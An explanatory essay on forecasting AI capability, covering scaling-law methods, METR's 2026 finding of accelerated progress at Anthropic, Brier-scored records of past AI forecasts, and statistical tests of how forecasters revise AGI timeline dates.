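Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put a shared ability score between compute and the benchmark. They used about 100 publicly available models instead of training new ones. The method works in three steps:

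1. Combine each model's results on standard benchmarks into a few ability scores.
2. Relate ability to training compute, letting each family of models differ in how efficiently it turns compute into ability.
3. Fit an S-curve from ability to the score on the benchmark of interest.

Weaker models can then help to forecast stronger ones, because they show where the S-curve starts to rise. Ruan and colleagues found that they could use simpler, non-agentic tests to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. But errors in forecasting ability add to errors in translating ability into a benchmark score, so a forecaster can get the growth in ability right and still miss the score.

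*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six such methods. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an ability score, using either a combined benchmark score or an Elo rating, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The paper backtested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to earlier models and comparing its predictions with the results of later ones.

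The forecast used release date to predict Elo rating, and Elo rating to predict the benchmark score. It projected that by the start of 2026, the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and agents with little elicitation would score 54%. Elicitation and specialised design therefore accounted for a difference of 33 points, far more than would result from most disagreements about the growth curve.

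Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate, because their method left out recent gains from giving models more computing power when they answer. The benchmark's faulty tests may explain part of the error. They limit even a perfect agent to around 84%, so an S-curve with its ceiling at 100% will overestimate scores.

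The backtest also supports the forecasts less than it might seem to, because it used standard language-model benchmarks, while the forecasts were for agents doing programming, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The link that held for the benchmarks may not hold for those agent tasks.

### Testing for a changed slope

A forecaster who suspects that growth has sped up can fit one line to the data before a chosen date and another to the data after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the growth rate did not change. The forecaster should choose the date for reasons independent of the data, because a search for the best-fitting break can easily find one even in steady growth, as happened in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

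A single jump can look like a change of slope. Suppose an ability score rises by 14 points a year, and one unusually strong model adds another 8 points once. Over the year that includes the jump, the score rises by 22 points, or 1.6 times the old rate. Over two years it rises by 36 points, or 1.3 times the old rate, and the ratio keeps falling towards 1 over longer periods. If the slope had changed, the ratio would stay high. One year of data after a suspected break is therefore weak evidence of a new trend.

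In its report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR's staff had access to internal data and interviews from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic had made as much progress in a year as in the previous two, according to METR's summary in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

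The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to hugobowne's notes on the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link it to the public index, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

METR's overall judgment that Anthropic's pace had about doubled has a wider range than the measured ratio, which averages a year of benchmark results. The judgment is about the current pace and also draws on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

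### What the public models show

The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. METR's data included three unreleased ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts that someone looking only at the public models could make a valid case that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. He was always sceptical of this view and thinks the internal models rule it out.

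Claude Opus 4.7 is the best evidence for the single jump. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's analysis, which fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6 and found growth of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was only one point above that line, or less than a month ahead of it. But it was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it can show only that the faster pace hadn't reached every Anthropic model, not that the frontier was still on the old trend.

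If 13.6 points a year is close to the earlier rate in METR's comparison, a ratio of 1.9 puts recent progress at about 26 points a year. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 17 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.5. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other work.

Results for future public models will help show whether there was a single jump at Mythos. If Anthropic releases models as strong as the internal ones and they score well above the old line on outside tests, a single jump will no longer explain the data. If the next few releases run parallel to the old line, a single jump will look more likely.

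### Whether a faster rate will last

Any projection depends on what is causing the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls that figure very uncertain. If the estimate is right, better models could speed up research further, and a straight line through the latest points would be too low.

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the frontier. A company can copy methods that others have shown to work, but this advantage ends when it takes the lead. Its growth would then slow to the pace of the frontier, and a forecast that extended the catch-up rate would be too high.

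Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both could be right, because companies also spend money on staff, data and computing power for experiments. Either way, a projection based only on training compute would have missed the acceleration.

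Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from weighing these causes properly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. That may help, but a company's account of itself is a poor substitute for the redacted evidence.

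METR saw no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months. This somewhat supports extending the trend to late 2027, but METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it says it isn't confident in the conclusion.

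## Comparing forecasts of AI capability with what happened

Many forecasts of AI come from people's judgment rather than from a fitted curve. Anyone can score such a forecast once its date has passed, provided the forecaster settled four things beforehand:

- a question with a definite answer
- a date
- a probability or, for a quantity, a range with a stated chance of containing the answer
- a rule for deciding the outcome

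Well-known predictions about AI often lack something needed to check them against what happened. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but "powerful AI" needs a more precise definition before anyone can judge whether the prediction came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* proposes a definition and gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true under it.

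People can disagree about how to score a forecast even when the question is precise. In June 2023, the best eligible score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 69.6%. A second method in the same paper scored about ten points higher, but its training data broke the contest's rules. GPT-4 later reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, and readers of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) disagreed about whether to count it. One found nothing in the question's wording that excluded it, while another pointed to an earlier comment that ruled out calculators.

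### One forecast and its Brier score

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier, superforecasters in a large forecasting tournament had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts had given it 8.6%.

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

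| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101 on a set of questions about real events.

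A score of 0.955 on one forecast is little evidence of poor calibration, even though it looks terrible. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and checking this requires a long list of forecasts. Someone who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and the forecast for that event will score 0.955. The olympiad result is still some evidence in the experts' favour, because they thought it nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

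### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. The first results appear in Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
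| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (robustness of image recognition) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, but a score of 50.3% was published on the day the question closed. Much of the size of this error was due to chance. The previous best was about 7%, so if the result had come out a day later, the forecast for the closing date would have been almost six points too high. The forecasters still underestimated progress regardless of that day's result, since by June 2023 the best score was already well above the forecast for 2025.

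Hypermind also limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made some forecasts look more confident than they were. As a check, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be higher than 50.3% in 2026.

The forecasters' optimism surprised Steinhardt in 2021, so he would probably have done worse than they did. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June, and the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt published, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. One of them had skipped that question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did, so forecasts from outside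 the companies can miss results that already exist.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions that resolved, four of which were about AI performance.

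| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because language models that improve faster than expected will raise all four scores together. The table is therefore stronger evidence than a single miss, but much weaker than four independent misses would be. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

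The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of at least 30. The low AI forecasts therefore don't reflect a general habit of underestimating new technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Its success can't have come from the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even more than people expected.

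### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores had become much better, at least among people who follow AI closely. AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the outcomes. Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

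| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
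| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the forecasters' ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. This is encouraging but limited evidence of calibration, because all the ranges for a benchmark are checked against the same outcome, so there are only five outcomes no matter how many people gave ranges.

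Luck also contributed to the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median after it was around 10% too high. The combined median of 40% was very close to the outcome because the two errors partly cancelled out.

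An outdated starting value explains around 40% of the shortfall in the revenue forecast, and the rest came from faster growth than people expected. The starting value of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the end-of-year total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from a start of $6.4 billion.

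Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about what guessing 50% each time would score.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that these forecasters were about right on benchmarks and expected human-level AI by around 2030, which "would naively indicate" that 2030 is on track. However, the benchmark results give no reason to prefer 2030 to a later date, because forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored as well as those who expected it sooner.

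### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's next survey closed in January 2026. Its questions cover the whole year, so it can't be fully scored until the year ends. A few other forecasts for 2026 can already be fully or mostly scored.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel in late 2025 to predict the best score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test, the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, more than double the median forecast for 2026.

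However, the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas a forecast of 14% amounts to about two. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. A reader also noted that earlier leading models had together solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The institute counts the best result even though the problems change over time, so the final answer can rise because of an unusually easy set or a lucky run, but it can't fall.

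The METR staff poll had even fewer respondents. In late 2025, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was under three hours, Nikola asked METR staff how long it would be at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. With ten respondents, one person moving from 0% to 100% would shift the average by ten points. Staff also put the chance that METR would publish a comparable figure at only about 60%, because it lacked long enough tasks.

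These forecasts were for faster growth than the trend, in which a doubling every seven months would have taken the horizon to only about ten hours. If the second-hand report of a 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra is right, the horizon has passed both thresholds, and the Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.50. But the November figure comes from a different set of tasks, so somebody has to decide whether it is comparable enough to settle the poll.

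Scoring forecasts before their deadline tends to find underestimates first, because a prediction that AI won't do something can fail at any time, while a prediction that it will can't fail until the deadline passes. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is an example. Its author made predictions in January and by early March thought her forecast for time horizons was clearly too low. In August she went back to ten other predictions after deciding that AI had probably already got a paper into a top mathematics journal, which she had said it wouldn't do that year, though the case was less clear on a closer look.

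### Forecasts that expected too much

Some of the best-known predictions about AI were much too optimistic. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He gave a date but no probability, and by 1985 the prediction had failed.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists, so the advice was wrong. The prediction is harder to judge because software can beat radiologists at finding certain abnormalities in images, but reading images is only part of their job, and Hinton didn't say which part he meant.

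Elon Musk's 2019 forecast for self-driving cars was easier to check. He said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. It had none that year and began a small service only in 2025.

*2025 in AI predictions* collects newer examples. Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, a prediction the compiler judged mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36.

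McLau's forecast would have scored very differently with a different deadline. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert also gave a 60% chance, but for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and a mathematician had proved one of these problems, the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof stands, the panel's forecast came true 14 years early and gets a Brier score of 0.16, although McLau's date was much closer to the actual one.

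### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That average covers very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was roughly $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the corrected curve, or 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve first published, which contained an error.

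The average also depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%. The paper's preferred figure, 65%, averages by category so that computing power does not dominate. Both methods are defensible, and the ten-point difference shows how rough the 65% is.

Another part of the shortfall arose because the forecasters later lowered their starting estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. One of them explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was more evidence about the level of progress than about its rate, and added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

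In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the *AI 2027* scenario again and estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* therefore predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was off by much less than Simon or Musk. The scenario was also faster than its authors' median forecast at the time. We don't yet know whether 2027 will bring what it describes.

### Does the direction of error depend on the question?

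The table below sorts the main forecasts by what they were about. The years are the ones the forecasts were for.

| Kind of question | Forecast too low | About right | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or contest score | MATH and MMLU (2022); olympiad gold, Cybench and OSWorld (2025); LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (2026) | RE-Bench and FrontierMath (2025) | Adversarial CIFAR-10 (2022); SWE-bench Verified (2025, in two forecasts) |
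| Real-world use and effects | AI companies' revenue (2025) | | Robotaxis (2020); radiologists (2021); OpenAI's valuation and public concern (2025) |
| General ability | | | Any human work (1985); smarter than any person (2025) |

When forecasters were wrong, they mostly underestimated AI's benchmark performance and overestimated its everyday use. Revenue is the important exception, since even a group with very high expectations of AI guessed only about half the true figure. People may pay for AI long before it replaces drivers or radiologists.

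The comparison between rows is not fair, though. Most of the benchmark forecasts are medians from contests and surveys, while several of the others are remarks by famous people that became well known because they were wrong. A proper test would ask the same forecasters both kinds of question. The AI Digest survey did this, but it included only two questions about use and effects, and the forecasts were too high on one and too low on the other.

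The limits of the scoring scale explain some of the pattern on benchmarks. The best score to date can't fall, so a forecast of 12.7% from a start of 6.9% could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low. Near the top of the scale, large errors are more likely to be overestimates. That fits SWE-bench Verified, where both forecasts were higher than the roughly 84% that its faulty tests seemed to allow. Epoch AI doubts that the faults limited scores this much, but it found that all the models it had run collectively solved only 87% of the problems, below the median forecast of 88%.

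A forecast can also be far too low for one kind of programming and too high for another in the same year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author underestimated time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected them to be about four times longer than on METR's suite, and now thinks they are around 20 times longer. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

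### Which questions get asked and which misses get remembered

People who write forecasting questions prefer ones that are easy to settle, and it is much easier to check a benchmark score than to determine whether AI has changed how hospitals work. They also tend to choose new tests on which models still do badly, because results on a saturated test are easy to predict. As a result, the record is full of the kind of question on which a low forecast can miss by the most.

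Many other forecasts are never recorded. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contest's forecasters, but almost none of them had published a prediction that anyone could score.

People also remember forecasts selectively. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier forecast in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a striking success but also lists errors in both directions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years before he expected, while the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. In January 2026, press coverage of his newer scenario, such as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), focused on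 the move to later dates. By November, the AI Futures Project (2026) said that an "intelligence explosion" looked likely in 2027 after all.

A forecaster can limit this kind of selection by publishing every prediction and grading all of them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has done so since 2018. It counts 33 of its 69 graded predictions as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48% if partly right predictions count as wrong and 67% if they count as right. Half of the ten predictions from 2025 were graded partly right, so how these are counted matters more than it used to. The forecasters also grade their own predictions.

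The forecasters say their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which was too early. Their 48% hit rate is hard to judge because they deliberately chose unlikely events but gave no probabilities. It would be excellent if they had thought each event had a 20% chance and poor if they had thought it had an 80% chance.

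## Reading the revisions of forecast dates

Revisions to a forecast date can reveal a problem long before anyone can check the forecast itself. Suppose a forecaster expects human-level AI in 2050 and later changes the date to 2045, then 2040, then 2035. If she expects her next revision to be earlier again, she should move the date now. A forecast that already uses all the available information should change only when there is news, and nobody can know in advance whether news will make the date earlier or later. Repeated revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that the forecaster gave too little weight to the trend.

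### Nordhaus's test

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a statistical test. He calls a forecast weakly efficient if the forecaster's own earlier forecasts could not be used to improve it. Past revisions should then not help predict the next revision or the final error. The test needs several forecasts of the same event, such as monthly forecasts of inflation in one year.

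In the invented example below, two people forecast the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year.

| | Jan | Mar | May | Jul | Sep | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecast | 60 | 64 | 68 | 71 | 74 | 76 |
| Ana's revision | | +4 | +4 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Ben's forecast | 60 | 64 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Ben's revision | | +4 | +1 | −3 | −1 | +2 |

To run the test, pair each revision with the one after it and estimate how much of a revision tends to repeat. The estimate is the sum of the products of the pairs, divided by the sum of the squares of the earlier revisions:

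- For Ana, it is (4×4 + 4×3 + 3×3 + 3×2) / (16 + 16 + 9 + 9) = 43/50, or 0.86.
- For Ben, it is (4 − 3 + 3 − 2) / (16 + 1 + 9 + 1) = 2/27, or 0.07.

Ben's revisions are close to unpredictable. A reader who knew Ana's habit could have improved on her March forecast by adding about 3.4 points (0.86 × 4), nearly all of her next revision.

Professional forecasters are more like Ana. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed new information slowly. The pattern fitted forecasters who dislike large, sudden changes because they look inconsistent. A run of revisions in one direction can therefore come from a forecaster who already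 sees the trend but reports it gradually.

According to *Analyzing fixed-event forecast revisions* (2013), economists usually read a positive correlation as smoothing and a negative one as over-reaction.

### Why the test is weak for AI dates

The test needs many revisions. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation forecasts, covered seven events with typically 23 monthly forecasts each, which gives about 150 revisions. Most published series of AI dates have between one and five revisions. If an efficient forecaster is equally likely to move a date either way, two revisions will go in the same direction half the time, three will do so a quarter of the time, and six about 3% of the time.

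A published forecast date can also change because a new survey asked different people, even if no one changed their mind. If one survey asks researchers whose median forecast is 2060 and the next asks others whose median has always been 2050, the published date moves ten years earlier.

Forecast dates also have a problem that inflation forecasts don't, because each date that passes without the milestone drops out of the forecast and pushes the median later. Someone who gives an event a 3.4% chance of happening each month will always put the median 20 months ahead. After a year without the event, that person's median date will be a year later, even if the forecast contained no mistake. A steady drift to later dates is therefore weaker evidence of error than a steady drift to earlier ones. Forecasters can avoid this problem by also publishing the probability that the event will happen by a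 fixed year, because an efficient forecaster's probability should not drift predictably in either direction.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who have published machine-learning papers when AI will match people. It asks them when machines will reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the median years from its first three surveys.

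| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The time remaining fell by seven years, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out in that interval, so respondents had plenty of news to take into account.

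Both HLMI revisions were towards earlier dates, but two revisions would agree in direction half the time by chance. In the same surveys, the forecast date for automating every occupation moved about 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Nordhaus's test would therefore give weak evidence of smoothing for HLMI and of over-reaction for the automation of every occupation. Even with the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the series has only three revisions.

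The answers to the two questions also conflict. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain some of the gap, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. It seems more likely that people picture specific jobs, such as surgeon or carpenter, when they read "every occupation" but think about "every task" in the abstract.

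Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for the year in which the chance of a milestone reaches 50% or for the chance of reaching it by a given year. Sarma and colleagues put such framing effects at 10 to 15 years, about the size of the 2023 revision. Each survey used both framings, so they can't easily explain the revision, but effects this large mean that a single median year deserves little weight.

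The change in who was surveyed is a bigger concern. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. About 85% of those invited in 2023 did not respond. The 13-year revision is probably too large to result only from the change of panel, but the exact figure does not measure how far any group of researchers changed its mind.

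### Metaculus moved later

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts and lets them update at any time. Sarma and colleagues report that its forecasts for AGI went from 50 years away to five by 2025. They see similar movement in surveys and computing-based models, and argue that the agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods aren't very independent, since forecasters react to the same product launches and read each other's work.

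After that, one of the Metaculus dates moved the other way. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for "weakly general AI" went from April 2027 to August 2028. Because the date moved 16 months later in 11 months, the milestone went from 20 months away to 25.

This is less of a reversal than it looks. Someone who gave the milestone the same chance every month would have moved the date 11 months later because it hadn't happened, which leaves only five months to explain. Part of that could come from the question's rules, which require one system to pass several specific tests, including a Turing test (in which judges try to tell the system from a person) and the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. AI can become far more capable without anyone running those tests, so some forecasters may have moved their dates because they doubted anyone would run them soon. Here too, the panel changes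 as forecasters join and leave the question.

### The AI Futures Project moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, offers the most detailed record of revisions because it explains them. Astral Codex Ten reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing the scenario. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, he and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Nikola, moved their dates later during 2025, and then Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" to earlier dates in early 2026. FutureSearch was not a neutral observer, because it had published more conservative dates of its own.

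The largest published move to later dates came from a change of model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model did, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. The three to five years is the difference between the two models, not how far the authors changed their minds that month. Four weeks later, the group published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

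The 2026 updates use three milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

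In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and METR's new task suite also showed faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

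Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This threefold reduction means 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. Roughly a third of his 18-month revision could therefore come from the lower requirement. The share would be smaller if doubling times keep shrinking, as his forecast allows.

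### The August update

By August, the group was less happy with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The medians became November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's were five to seven months earlier than in April.

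The authors called this a slight change, and it is much smaller than their uncertainty. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The date from their simplest uplift method can easily move without any new evidence. The method assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed AI provides, doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

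| Change to one input | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | spring 2030 |

The authors discuss all three alternative figures. The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. Such deference is a sensible way to reach an estimate, but it makes the forecasters' revisions less independent of each other.

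The August post also clarified that the dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible. A reader who had taken the April dates as predictions that allowed for pauses and regulation would be comparing two different kinds of forecast.

### The November update

The largest recent revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

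The headline date is for a different milestone than the April and August dates. Kokotajlo's August date for an Automated Coder was already November 2027, so a reader who compared the two headlines would conclude that he had barely changed his forecast. But his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been around the end of 2028, so the actual revision was about a year or more. Lifland's revision was larger, from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

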